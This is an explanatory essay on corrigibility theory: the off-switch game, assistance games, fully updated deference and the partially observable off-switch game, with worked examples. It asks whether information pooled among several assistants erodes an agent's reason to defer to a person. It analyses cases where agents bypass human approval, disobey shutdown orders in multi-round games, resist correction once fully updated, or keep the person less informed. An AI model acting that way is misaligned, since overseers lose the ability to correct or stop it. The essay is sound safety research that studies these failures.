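# Whether deliberately maintained value uncertainty survives information sharing between agents

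## Why an agent unsure of its objective defers to people

Several AI safety proposals try to keep agents correctable by leaving them unsure what people want. An unsure agent can benefit from being interrupted, because the person who stops it may know something it does not. If it were certain of its objective, it would have little reason to accept the interruption, which could only keep it from doing what it already believes is right. Researchers worked out this argument for one agent serving one person. It is less clear whether the argument holds when several agents serve the same person and tell each other what they have learned.

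Suppose a woman has three AI assistants, which manage her money, her calendar and her flat. The money assistant finds that she rents a storage unit full of old furniture and has not visited it for two years. It could cancel the contract and have the contents cleared, and she would probably be glad. But she may still want the furniture, and losing it would then be much worse than paying the rent, so the assistant asks her first. Now the calendar assistant reports that she turned down a friend's offer to drive the furniture over, and the flat assistant reports that she has just bought a new table and sofa. Each report makes it more likely that she wants to get rid of the old furniture, and at some point the money assistant may be sure enough to cancel without asking. She might even welcome that for furniture, but it is more worrying when asking is meant to be a safety mechanism, because her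 answer would have caught a mistake that all three assistants shared.

Products already offer a simple version of this sharing. Google's *ICYMI* (2026) explains how users can import chat histories and AI-written summaries from other AI apps into Gemini, the company's assistant.

The money assistant starts with *value uncertainty*, a probability distribution over what the person it serves wants. Doubt about other facts, such as whether the storage company gives refunds, does not count. Value uncertainty is *deliberately maintained* when a designer tries to preserve it, for example by limiting what the agent learns or how strongly it updates on what it learns. The designer wants the agent to be *corrigible*, meaning willing to let people correct it, modify it or switch it off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) adds that a corrigible agent must not deceive or manipulate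 its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must make any agents it builds corrigible too.

One way to make an agent defer to people is to write a reward for obedience into its goals, but the size of that reward is hard to set. If the reward for shutting down on command is too small, the agent will accept some loss to keep people from pressing the shutdown button, and if it is too large, the agent will accept some loss to get the button pressed. Making the agent uncertain about its objective can avoid this problem. The designer attaches no special reward to the button, and the agent doesn't interfere with it because a press carries information about what people want.

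### Learning what a person wants

The usual framework for this idea is *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, which Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) define in a paper of the same name as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter that describes the human's preferences and that only the human observes. The robot starts with a *prior*, its belief about the parameter before any evidence, and watches what the human does. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the belief after the evidence, by giving more weight to each possible preference the better it predicts what the robot saw. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot can play optimally using only the current state of the world and this belief, without remembering the history behind it.

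Suppose a number between 0 and 1 measures how much a human prefers paperclips to staples, and a robot at first considers every value equally likely. The human can make two items. She makes two staples if the number is below one third, one of each if it lies in the middle third, and two paperclips otherwise. If the robot sees her make two staples, its posterior becomes uniform over the lowest third. This one observation reduces the variance of its belief from 1/12 to 1/108. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who give this example, show that when the robot then has to work alone, it should act as if the number were the mean of its belief, 1/6. It therefore makes as many staples as it can.

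Uncertainty changes the robot's behaviour only if it can still learn something before it commits to an action. Once it can't learn more, it acts just as a robot with the same mean estimate and no uncertainty would.

Games of this type are now mostly called *assistance games*, and *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents them as an alternative to training assistants on human ratings. Both players gain when the agent learns quickly, so the human has a reason to teach and the agent has a reason to study her. Better algorithms speed up the learning, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of assistance games in which a single step resolves all doubt about the goal. The framework therefore starts the agent off uncertain and then rewards both players for removing that uncertainty. A designer who wants to preserve it has to work against these incentives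 and accept a less useful agent, because the agent stays less sure than its evidence warrants.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of interruption to a single decision. The agent moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or *defer*, which means telling the person what it plans to do and waiting for her to either let the action go ahead or switch the agent off.

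Let U be the true value of the action to the person. The payoff is U if the action happens, with or without her permission, and 0 if the agent ends up switched off. The person and the agent share this payoff, but only she knows U. The agent's belief about U has mean μ and variance σ².

Acting at once is worth μ to the agent on average and switching itself off is worth 0, so on its own judgement it can get the larger of the two. If it waits, it collects U only when she lets the action go ahead. Let π(U) be the chance that she does. The incentive to wait is the difference:

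Δ = E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0)

The agent waits when Δ is positive and has no reason to when Δ is negative.

Suppose first that she never errs. She permits the action whenever U is positive and blocks it whenever U is negative, so waiting yields U in the first case and 0 in the second. Acting at once yields less than waiting when U is negative, switching off yields less when U is positive, and otherwise each yields the same as waiting. Waiting is therefore never worse than either alternative, so Δ cannot be negative whatever the agent believes, and it is strictly positive if the agent gives some probability to both signs of U.

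In a numerical version of the storage unit example, the money assistant believes with probability 3/4 that clearing the unit is worth 4 to the woman, and with probability 1/4 that it is worth −8. Clearing it at once has an expected value of 3 − 2 = 1. Waiting is worth 3, because she will veto the bad case. The difference, Δ, is 2, which is the expected harm that her veto prevents. The assistant prefers to ask even though it already thinks clearing the unit is a good idea.

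Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the result to the theorem in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The agent learns the sign of U from the person's decision. Waiting for her helps only because her decision is linked to what is good for her. If lightning switched the agent off equally often, the agent would learn nothing from it, and waiting for the bolt would never beat the better of acting and shutting down.

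### A person who makes mistakes

Deferring also has a downside, because people make mistakes. Suppose the woman gives the wrong answer with probability ε, in good cases and bad ones alike. By waiting, the assistant avoids the harm of 8 whenever she correctly says no, and loses the gain of 4 whenever she wrongly says no. With the probabilities above, the first outweighs the second as long as ε is below 2/5, so the assistant would still ask even if she were wrong more than a third of the time.

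Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the same calculation works for any belief the agent holds and any pattern of errors the person makes. Whether the agent defers depends on five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good, its average value if it is bad, and how reliably the person decides in each case.

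The original paper uses a more specific picture, in which she errs more often when little is at stake. The chance that she lets the action proceed is

π(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone she is. With β = 1, she approves an action worth 1 to her about 73% of the time, and one worth 3 about 95% of the time. As β approaches zero she stops erring, and as β grows her decision approaches a coin toss. For an agent whose belief about U is Gaussian, the bell-shaped distribution, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the incentive into two parts:

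Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| P(C)

Here π′ is the rate at which her chance of approving rises with U, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules what the agent would have done alone. The second term is the loss from overruling if it were random. The first term is the benefit of overruling, and it includes the variance of the agent's belief as a factor. As an example of when an agent should not defer, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a self-driving car that takes an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has almost no doubt about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the child an off switch.

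They plotted the boundary between waiting and not waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, proved a formula for it. With a Gaussian belief and the error pattern above, the agent waits exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

and at equality it is indifferent.

The proof starts with positive μ, where the agent's alternative to waiting is to act. Waiting then changes the outcome only when the person says no, which she does with probability 1/(1 + e^(U/β)), and each no changes the payoff by −U. So Δ is the average of −U/(1 + e^(U/β)) over the agent's belief. That fraction equals −e^(−U/2β) times U/(e^(U/2β) + e^(−U/2β)). Multiplying the Gaussian belief curve by e^(−U/2β) gives, up to a constant factor, the same curve moved to the left by σ²/(2β). The remaining function is antisymmetric, meaning its value at −U is minus its value at U, so it averages to zero over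 a symmetric curve centred on zero. The shifted curve is centred there exactly when μ = σ²/(2β), which makes Δ zero. If μ is larger, the average is positive and the minus sign in front makes Δ negative; if μ is smaller, Δ is positive. For negative μ the same argument holds in mirror image, with the agent's alternative to waiting being to switch itself off.

In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, an agent thinks an advertising campaign is worth μ = 0.48 on average, with σ = 1 and β = 1. This is just below the threshold of 0.5 for launching, so the agent waits. It values waiting at 0.49 and launching at 0.48. If the variance were below 0.96, with μ and β unchanged, it would launch without asking.

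### What evidence does to the incentive

In the formula, the incentive to wait depends on σ. If that agent's mean stays at 0.48 while its uncertainty shrinks, the incentive changes as follows.

| σ | Δ if the person never errs | Δ if β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.204 | 0.007 |
| 0.5 | 0.045 | −0.130 |
| 0.25 | 0.003 | −0.170 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.183 |

If the person never errs, the agent's expected gain from deferring, Δ, stays positive but falls to zero as its uncertainty, σ, does. A fully certain agent is then indifferent, and even a slight drawback to asking would lead it to act alone. If the person sometimes errs, Δ reaches zero while the agent still has a fair amount of doubt, and with any less doubt the agent expects to do better without her. Benavoli et al. (2025) reach a matching conclusion in *The AI Off-Switch Problem as a Signalling Game*, using several models of imperfect human reasoning.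 They find that an AI system leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the person's utility.

Evidence lowers σ when the agent's belief about U is Gaussian and it sees a noisy observation of U with Gaussian error of variance s². Precision is one divided by variance, and precisions add, so the new variance is 1/(1/σ² + 1/s²). The new mean lies between the old mean and the observed value, closer to whichever is more precise. If σ² and s² are both 1, one observation halves the variance, whatever its value. With β = 1, the range of means at which the agent will wait then shrinks from between −0.5 and 0.5 to between −0.25 and 0.25. The mean also moves, and may move towards zero, so one observation does not always end deference. For beliefs of other shapes, a surprising observation can raise the variance, although the agent must expect evidence to lower it on average.

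The storage unit example shows the same thing without Gaussians. The money assistant began with odds of 3 to 1 that the woman wants the furniture gone. Suppose it then learns from two colleagues that she turned down the friend's offer and bought the new table and sofa, and that each action is six times as likely if she wants the furniture gone. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given her real wishes, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by both ratios, giving 3 × 6 × 6, or 108 to 1. The assistant's incentive to ask a person who never errs falls from 2 to about 0.07, and the error rate it will tolerate falls from 2 in 5 to 1 in 55. Both fall solely because of the colleagues' information, since she judges her own wishes as well as before and the assistant's goal is still to do what is best for her.

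### Other sources of information

Even for a single agent, the argument rests on conditions that may fail. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, point out that the original game gives the person and the agent the same payoff, lets the agent ask without penalty, ends after one round, and assumes that the person knows everything the agent knows. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, adds that an agent may not value learning, or may doubt that the person's decision would reveal her actual preferences. Soares and colleagues doubted early on that uncertainty about goals would make an agent corrigible. Their example is an agent programmed to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It may be quite unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this best and accept correction on that, but it will not accept correction of the goal itself, so it will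 resist people who try to switch it off because they object to being drugged.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' game, the person's decision is the only source of information about U. They write that an agent with another source might have reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide by itself. This limitation bears most directly on sharing, because for an assistant among other assistants, the others are such a source. Agrawal and colleagues mainly study how agents' actions interfere with each other. They hold every belief fixed at the moment of decision and leave open how information sharing affects corrigibility.

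Whether the uncertainty survives depends on what the agents share. They may pool *observations*, the record of what the person said and did. They may exchange *beliefs* about how probable each preference is, without the evidence behind them. An agent may see only another's *choices*, such as going ahead without asking, and infer what the other must have known. Developers can also merge the numerical parameters of several *learned models*, or train one model on the *outputs* of another, which is called distillation. Gemini's import tool already combines observations with something closer to beliefs, since it takes in both chat histories and summaries written by other assistants. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes the contents of such a summary as "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". If an assistant receives only the summary, it cannot tell how many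 remarks the summary is based on, or whether it has already counted some of them itself.

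## Which uncertainty gives an agent a reason to defer

An agent can be very unsure what a person wants and still have no reason to ask her. Suppose the woman's money assistant finds an old savings account, and moving the balance to a newer one is worth either 1 or 13 to her, with equal probability. Measured by variance, the assistant is less sure about the savings (36) than it was about the storage unit before the colleagues' reports (27). But she would approve the move in both cases, so her answer could not change what the assistant does, and Δ is zero. Δ would be no higher if the move might harm her but she knew nothing about savings accounts, because the assistant would then learn nothing from her answer.

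The LessWrong forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* proposes *expected information gain* as a better measure than uncertainty. This is how far the agent expects its later belief to differ from its present one. It is calculated by averaging the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, over the evidence the agent might see. If the woman never errs, the money assistant expects to gain 0.81 bits from her answer about the storage unit. Once its colleagues' reports have raised the odds to 108 to 1, it expects to gain only 0.08 bits.

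An agent that expects to learn more has a reason to be careful in the meantime. This expectation gives it a reason to defer to a person only if her decision will reveal the information and the agent can't get it more easily elsewhere.

### Learning from someone else

Hadfield-Menell et al. warned that an agent with another source of information might bypass the person. In the storage unit example, a small difference in accuracy is enough to give the agent a reason to do so. Before any colleague reports, the good case adds 3 to the expected value of clearing the unit and the bad case subtracts 2. Suppose the woman answers wrongly one time in ten. Waiting for her is then worth 3 × 0.9 − 2 × 0.1, or 2.5. Suppose also that the calendar assistant has read enough of her messages to answer the same question, and that it is wrong one time in twenty, independently of her mistakes. Following its advice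 is worth 3 × 0.95 − 2 × 0.05, or 2.75.

The money assistant could consult both, but once it has heard from the calendar assistant, it would gain nothing by asking her. If the calendar assistant advises clearing the unit, the odds that this is right rise from 3:1 to 57:1. Her wrong refusals would then lose 0.39 on average, more than the 0.12 her right ones would save. If the calendar assistant advises against clearing it, the odds fall to 3:19, and waiting for her is worth −0.2, which is worse than leaving the unit alone. So the money assistant decides without her either way, although it is still somewhat unsure. If she never erred, asking her would still be worthwhile, but the gain would be only 0.14 after advice to clear the unit.

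Other agents that serve the same person are unusually good substitutes for her as a source of information about her values. They have watched her in situations that the first agent never saw, they reply at once, and they can't veto the action. Consulting them is also less conspicuous than disabling an off switch, yet it leaves the agent with nothing to ask her.

A single agent can also learn by staying switched on. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) extends the off-switch game to 100 rounds and gives the agent two possible actions, one of them harmful. The agent proposes the harmful action, and the person tells it to shut down. In a one-round game it would obey. With 99 rounds left, it does better to disobey, treat the order as evidence against that action, do nothing for a round, and then propose the other action.

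Freedman and Gleave find that a small change restores obedience. If the person can also reply "wait", meaning that the agent should drop this proposal but stay on, then an order to shut down implies that no other proposal is worth making, and the agent has no reason to ignore it. This still depends on her judging well and on questions taking little time or effort. She may find it hard to judge a plan that runs over many rounds, and a household robot that asks permission before it picks up each mug would be useless. An agent that takes the burden of asking into account will sometimes act without her.

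### The argument from full updating

The same reasoning leads to a general objection to using value uncertainty as a safety mechanism, set out in Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*. The objection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation. It challenges the research programme behind assistance games at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which the computer scientist Stuart Russell founded.

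The argument takes the case for deference as its starting point. The agent gives each of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, a one-third probability of being right. Each function scores every possible outcome. No outcome is close to the best under all three; if one were, the agent could simply bring it about. The agent believes that people's behaviour reflects the right function. If U₂ is right, for example, people left to themselves will do things that score fairly well under U₂. The agent starts to act on U₁ and sees its programmers heading for the shutdown button. It infers that U₁ is wrong and divides its belief equally between U₂ and U₃.

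It now has five options: carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, pursue the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and leave matters to the people. To see why it might shut down, suppose that if it knew whether U₂ or U₃ was right, it could achieve an outcome worth 100 under that function and nothing under the other. The best compromise is worth 55 under each, and people acting alone would achieve an outcome worth 60. Betting on U₂ or U₃ is worth 50 on average, so shutting down is the best of these choices. The agent defers to people much less capable than it is because they will at least pursue the right thing.

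This depends on the candidates being hard to reconcile. If U₂ counts paperclips and U₃ counts staples, a universe with half of each would probably score better on average than anything people are likely to do. With many dissimilar candidates, compromises get worse and people's knowledge becomes more useful. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) points out that with a million candidates, shutdown would be the better choice even if what people pursue correlated only slightly with the agent's true objective.

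Arbital then adds a sixth option, in which the agent avoids shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can about which function is right, and then acts on what it has learned. If the agent expects to identify the right function nine times in ten, this option has an expected value of 90. It would beat shutting down at any success rate above 60%. Shutdown was attractive because people's behaviour was assumed to reflect the right function, but the same assumption means the agent can find that function by watching them.

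This matters even before the agent has finished learning. If it can foresee that it will eventually want to act without people, it has a reason to protect that opportunity now. Arbital uses T for the objective that the agent's belief settles on after all the evidence it can reasonably obtain, and concludes that a sufficiently intelligent agent will be just as corrigible or incorrigible as if its designers had given it T from the start. If T is far from what people want, the initial uncertainty has not helped them. The agent would also resist attempts to change its learning rule, since a different rule would lead to a different T.

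Blocking the sixth option by making the agent believe that no observation can show which function is right would conflict with the other assumptions. The agent defers only if it expects people to behave differently depending on which function is right, and in that case their behaviour is evidence about which one it is. If people would do much the same whichever function is right, and do fairly well under all of them, a capable agent could probably find something that does even better under all of them. If people's behaviour has no connection to the right function, the agent gains nothing by deferring to them.

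The agent is then left with uncertainty that it cannot resolve. Like the robot that had to choose between paperclips and staples on its own, it acts on an average:

P(1)U₁ + P(2)U₂ + P(3)U₃

where P(1), P(2) and P(3) are its final probabilities. This is a fixed objective like any other. In the numerical example, if neither the agent nor the people could ever tell U₂ from U₃, shutting down would be worth only 30, since people would achieve 60 under one function and nothing under the other, with even odds that they had picked the right one. The agent would keep the compromise worth 55 and would not defer. Deliberately maintained uncertainty therefore supports deference only if the person's decision can resolve it, and a designer who makes it permanent removes the reason to ask along with the means to learn.

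### What the two sides assume

Russell and Yudkowsky debated the argument in comments that Astral Codex Ten published in October 2022. Russell answered that the agent should start from a weak prior, broad enough to include the truth, and converge on the truth gradually. He said that while it can still learn, it will act cautiously, ask permission and observe. In his view, an agent can become certain of a terrible objective only if its prior gave every better one a probability of zero. He added that if the prior excluded the true function but included one so close that people lost only 0.1% of the achievable value, the result would probably still be much better than what they could achieve unaided.

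Russell also applied the off-switch result to the sixth option. Staying on to observe is an action whose value to people may be uncertain, for example if the agent is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line. In that case, the agent should propose to keep observing and let people refuse. If observing is certain to be harmless, Russell saw no problem with it.

This answers the worry about the observation phase better than the worry about what comes after it. Once the agent has learned enough, the off-switch result gives it at best a weak preference for asking, and only if people never err and asking has no drawbacks. Yudkowsky replied that the agent stops exploring when it expects no further useful evidence, which can happen well before it is certain. He expects that any learning rule people currently know how to state would by then have led the agent to an average far from human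 values. If someone found the right rule, the agent would do what people want, but it still wouldn't let them correct it.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach can challenge the first half of this reply. In Arbital's example, the programmers press the button even though the agent believes staying on would be better for them under every remaining candidate value function, so either the programmers or the agent must be mistaken. If the programmers are mistaken, an agent that resists is serving them by their own standards. If the agent is mistaken because its candidates never included the true function, the cause is a bad prior, and an agent with a single fixed objective could be wrong in the same way. A prior spread over all computer programs would include the true function, but nobody can calculate with such a prior in practice.

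The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes the approach in Arbital's *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. The system observes what its user says and does, infers her preferences, and tries to improve the world according to them. With unlimited data, the result depends entirely on the inference, which can go wrong if the system has a wrong model of how people's behaviour relates to their wishes. Full updating is a serious objection for anyone who hoped that uncertainty would protect people even if the inference went wrong. It matters less to someone who thinks that unlimited data is a long way off, or that the science of human decision-making will improve quickly enough to keep the agent's best guess acceptable.

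Both sides accept that an agent has less reason to defer as it runs out of things to learn, but they disagree about whether it will have learned the right thing by then. One contributor to the LessWrong discussion was content with such an agent, provided its distribution over utility functions was sound, and called it "aligned but not corrigible". I would not count this as a solution, because corrigibility is meant for cases where the designers got something wrong without noticing, and nobody can tell from outside whether the distribution was sound. Sharing matters to both sides because agents learn faster when they tell each other what they have seen. If deference is safe only while an agent still has much to learn, sharing shortens that period.

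An agent would still have some reasons to defer after full updating. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that an agent that knows a person's preferences exactly may still lack a fact she knows, and may choose something she knows to be disastrous. In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) likewise distinguishes an override's value as evidence about the goal from its value in correcting the agent's mistakes in pursuing that goal. An agent that expects neither benefit can only lose from human oversight.

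In other proposals, the request itself gives the agent a reason to defer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives the example of a dog that would rather eat what it has picked up on a walk, but drops it when its owner asks. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, give a shutdown instruction absolute priority over the agent's other tasks, so no gain from those tasks can outweigh it. Such an agent does not obey in order to learn something, so learning more from other agents would not remove its reason to obey.

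### When the person and the agent each know something

The argument from full updating is informal, but part of it has an exact counterpart in the *partially observable off-switch game* of Garber and colleagues. In this game, the state is random, and the person and the agent each receive an observation that depends on it, so neither necessarily knows the full state. The players have the same moves as in the original game, and their shared payoff depends on the state and on whether the action happens. Garber and colleagues look for optimal pairs of strategies, which are those with the highest expected payoff. They assume that the person is rational and that asking her does not reduce the payoff.

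The agent has *redundant observations* if, given what the person has observed, the agent's observation says nothing more about the state. In symbols, Oᴬ is independent of S given Oᴴ, where S is the state and Oᴬ and Oᴴ are the observations of the agent and the human. The person's observations can be redundant in the same way. Garber and colleagues' Proposition 4.3 covers both cases:

- If the agent's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair of strategies in which it always waits.
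- If the person's observations are redundant, there is an optimal pair in which it never waits.

The second result is easiest to see when the agent knows exactly what the person has observed. It can then predict her answer, act if she would say yes or shut down if she would say no, and get the same payoff as if it had waited. The original off-switch game is an example of the first case, because the person knows everything the agent knows and also knows her own preferences. A fully updated agent is an example of the second case. Under the proposition, such an agent has no reason to wait, though it may still do so because waiting doesn't lower the payoff in this game.

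Between these extremes, the agent may do best to ask about some things and not others. In Garber and colleagues' *File Deletion Game*, a person wants to delete some files, and her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, with equal probability. Only she knows which. Her assistant has obtained code from another agent, and only the assistant knows whether it is legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for version 2.0. Both types are equally likely. Running the code has these payoffs, and not running it is worth 0:

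| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing the type of code. On version 1.0 the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On version 2.0 it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees, and the expected payoff overall is 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. Legacy code then yields 1 on average, and modern code yields 2.5 because she blocks it on version 1.0 and allows it on version 2.0. The expected payoff rises to 1.75, and no other pair of policies is optimal. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational person when the code is legacy, even though it shares her goal and doesn't know which version she has.

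They could do better still by talking. If the assistant tells her the type of code, or she tells the assistant her version, whoever receives the information can make every decision correctly, and the expected payoff rises to 2. Garber and colleagues prove more generally that when the agent can communicate everything it has observed, some optimal pair of policies has the agent always defer, and when the person can communicate everything she has observed, some optimal pair has the agent never defer. The payoff alone gives no reason to prefer either direction of communication, but only communication from the agent to the person keeps the decision with the person.

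Partial improvements can have surprising effects. In a variant of the game, the operating system is version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and the code is of type A or B, again with equal probabilities:

| Operating system | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

In this example, giving the person more information makes the assistant defer less. If she can see only the first digit of her version number, the assistant does best by always waiting, for an expected payoff of 1. If she can see the full number, always waiting would yield 7/6, but the assistant can get 4/3 by running type A code without asking and waiting only with type B. She can then infer from its waiting that the code is type B, so she can block it on version 1.0, where it would crash the computer, and allow it on the others.

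Garber and colleagues prove that several other plausible ways to encourage deference can also reduce it. The agent can wait less often when it has less information, when the person can send fewer messages, or when the agent itself has a greater variety of messages to send. In some games, giving the agent one extra message takes it from always waiting to almost never waiting. Each of these changes affects which combinations of states the players can single out for action, and the best available combination may require the agent to wait more or less than before.

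More information or more expressive messages never lower the expected payoff of an optimal pair. This result is reassuring only if the payoff captures everything people care about, and Garber and colleagues doubt that it always will. The result also assumes that the person understands the agent's strategy well enough to draw conclusions from being asked. If she ignores what the question implies, giving her more information can lower the payoff, and the agent may gain by keeping her less informed. Their examples prove that these effects are possible, but don't show how often they occur outside constructed games.

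*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts this game by specifying a small set of utility functions for the agent, and proves that they are sufficient for corrigibility in a single round. One part of the construction checks whether the agent ends up off if it waits and the person tells it to shut down. The designer thus builds concern for a working off switch into the agent's goals, instead of relying only on what the person's answer might reveal.

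Garber and colleagues' results on messages concern communication between the person and the agent. Reports from other agents add to what the agent has observed, but they leave the person's knowledge unchanged unless the agent passes them on. This alone does not determine whether the agent will defer less, because in some games more information makes it defer more often. The effect is clearer when the reports are about the person's preferences, since pooling enough of them can make her observations redundant.

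## Pooling observations of human preferences

The amount of data needed to end deference depends on how noisy the data are and how well the person judges. This amount is easiest to calculate when agents share raw observations and update on them correctly.

Suppose n agents serve the same person, and each has made one observation of U, the value to her of a proposed action. Each observation equals U plus an independent Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance s². The agents start with the same Gaussian prior for U, with mean 0 and variance σ₀². Each sends the others its observation rather than its conclusions, so they all end up with the same belief.

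Precisions add, so the variance and mean of that belief are

σ² = 1 / (1/σ₀² + n/s²)

μ = σ² · n x̄ / s²

where x̄ is the average of the n observations. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, derives these formulas for a single observation and notes that the variance does not depend on what the observer saw. A designer can therefore work out in advance how sure the group will be after n observations, though not what it will be sure of.

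The agents wait when |μ| ≤ σ²/(2β), the threshold that Agrawal and colleagues proved. Here σ² appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

n|x̄| ≤ s² / (2β)

The prior variance cancels out. A wider prior leaves the agents less sure, but it lets the same observations move their mean further, and the two effects offset each other exactly. If the prior has mean zero, a designer cannot make deference last longer by widening the prior.

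The left side of the condition is the absolute value of the sum of all the observations, and the right side is a limit that stays the same however many agents contribute. If the action matters to the person, the sum grows roughly in proportion to n and passes the limit after about s²/(2β|U|) observations. If U is zero, the errors cancel only in part. The typical size of their sum grows with the square root of n, so the probability that the sum is within the limit still approaches zero as n grows.

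With a prior variance of 1, s² = 1, β = 0.5 and an average observation of 0.4, the limit is 1, and the sum is 0.4 after one observation, 0.8 after two and 1.2 after three.

| Observations pooled | μ | σ² | Choice if β = 0.5 | Δ if the person never errs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | wait | 0.193 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.33 | wait | 0.121 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | act | 0.084 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.17 | act | 0.048 |
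| 10 | 0.36 | 0.09 | act | 0.017 |

If three agents have each observed exactly 0.4, then acting alone, each would wait. After pooling their observations, all three would act without asking the person, although none of them has observed anything new about her. They still think there is a 27% chance that the action would harm her, but they act because they expect her mistaken refusals to lose more value than her correct ones save.

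Agents defer longer to a better judge. If β is 0.05, the limit rises to 10 and the agents wait until they have pooled more than 25 observations. A designer could also make the agents treat each observation as noisier than it is. If they assume s² = 4, they wait for up to ten observations instead of two. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied this kind of change for a single agent and found that the average payoff was highest when the agent's variance matched the correct posterior. In the pooled case, the designer gives up some of that payoff for a limit four times as high, which a large enough group will still exceed.

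### When the person never errs

The last column of the table is for a person who always decides correctly. For a Gaussian belief with positive mean, the incentive to wait is then

Δ = σφ(μ/σ) − μΦ(−μ/σ)

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(z) is the area under it to the left of z. This stays positive, but after ten observations it is less than a tenth of what it was after one. If asking takes up her time and this costs 0.05, in the same units as U, the agents will ask her when they have pooled four observations but not when they have pooled five.

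The same thing happens with beliefs of any shape. For a belief b, write

Δ(b) = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where both averages are over b. The first term is what the agent gets by asking, and the second is the most it can get alone. Now imagine mixing two beliefs, for example by tossing a coin to decide which of them is right. The first term for the mixture is simply the average of its values for the two beliefs. The second term is at most the average of its values, because an agent that knew how the coin had landed could choose differently in the two cases, and an agent that doesn't know has to make one choice for both. The second term is therefore a convex function of the belief, and Δ, which subtracts it, is concave.

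An agent's posterior must equal its prior on average. As Liang puts it, if you expected new information to change your mind in a particular direction, you would already have changed it. Jensen's inequality states that the average value of a concave function is never more than its value at the average. Applied to Δ, this gives

E[Δ(posterior)] ≤ Δ(prior)

So an agent that is about to receive data must expect them to reduce the value of asking, or at best leave it unchanged.

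The size of the reduction is easy to find. On average, data do not change the first term of Δ, since a person who never errs makes the right decision with or without them. They raise the second term by V, the amount by which they improve the agent's own decisions. Therefore

Δ(prior) = V + E[Δ(posterior)]

and every improvement in the agent's own decisions comes out of the value of asking. In the storage unit example, the calendar assistant's advice raised what the money assistant could achieve alone from 1 to 2.75, so V is 1.75. If the woman never errs, the value of asking her therefore falls from 2 to 0.25 on average.

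David Blackwell's theorem, from the early 1950s, extends the result to comparisons between two sources of data. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce it from the other by adding noise or discarding information, without knowing the truth. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives three equivalent conditions: the first source is a garbling of the second; every decision strategy available with the first is also available with the second; and every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever its prior and losses, does at least as well with the second. When these hold, V is at least as large with the second source, and the expected value of asking is no larger.

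Each agent's own record is a garbling of the pooled record, because discarding the other agents' observations recovers it. Pooling therefore never raises the expected value of asking a person who never errs, whatever the decision. But Blackwell's order does not rank every pair of sources. The calendar assistant may know more about the woman's friendships and the flat assistant more about her taste in furniture, so which of them needs her answer more depends on the question.

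### Observations that raise the value of asking

These results hold on average, but a particular observation can increase the value of asking. Suppose an action is worth 1 or −1 to the person with equal probability, and each observation indicates the correct sign with probability 3/4. Asking is worth 0.5 before any observation and 0.25 after the first. If the second observation agrees with the first, asking is worth 0.1. If it disagrees, the two cancel out and asking is worth 0.5 again. They agree with probability 5/8, so the average after two observations is still 0.25. Liang uses observations with these probabilities to show that a second one can have no value for a decision even though it changes the agent's belief. A third observation would reduce the average to about 0.16.

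Unexpected evidence can matter much more when the agent is nearly certain. The money assistant had reached odds of 108 to 1 that the woman wants the furniture gone, and asking her was worth about 0.07. Suppose it then learns that she has prepaid next year's rent on the unit, which is 36 times as likely if she wants to keep the furniture. The odds return to 3 to 1, and asking is worth 2 again. Pooling can therefore make an agent defer again if one of the other agents has seen something that the rest missed.

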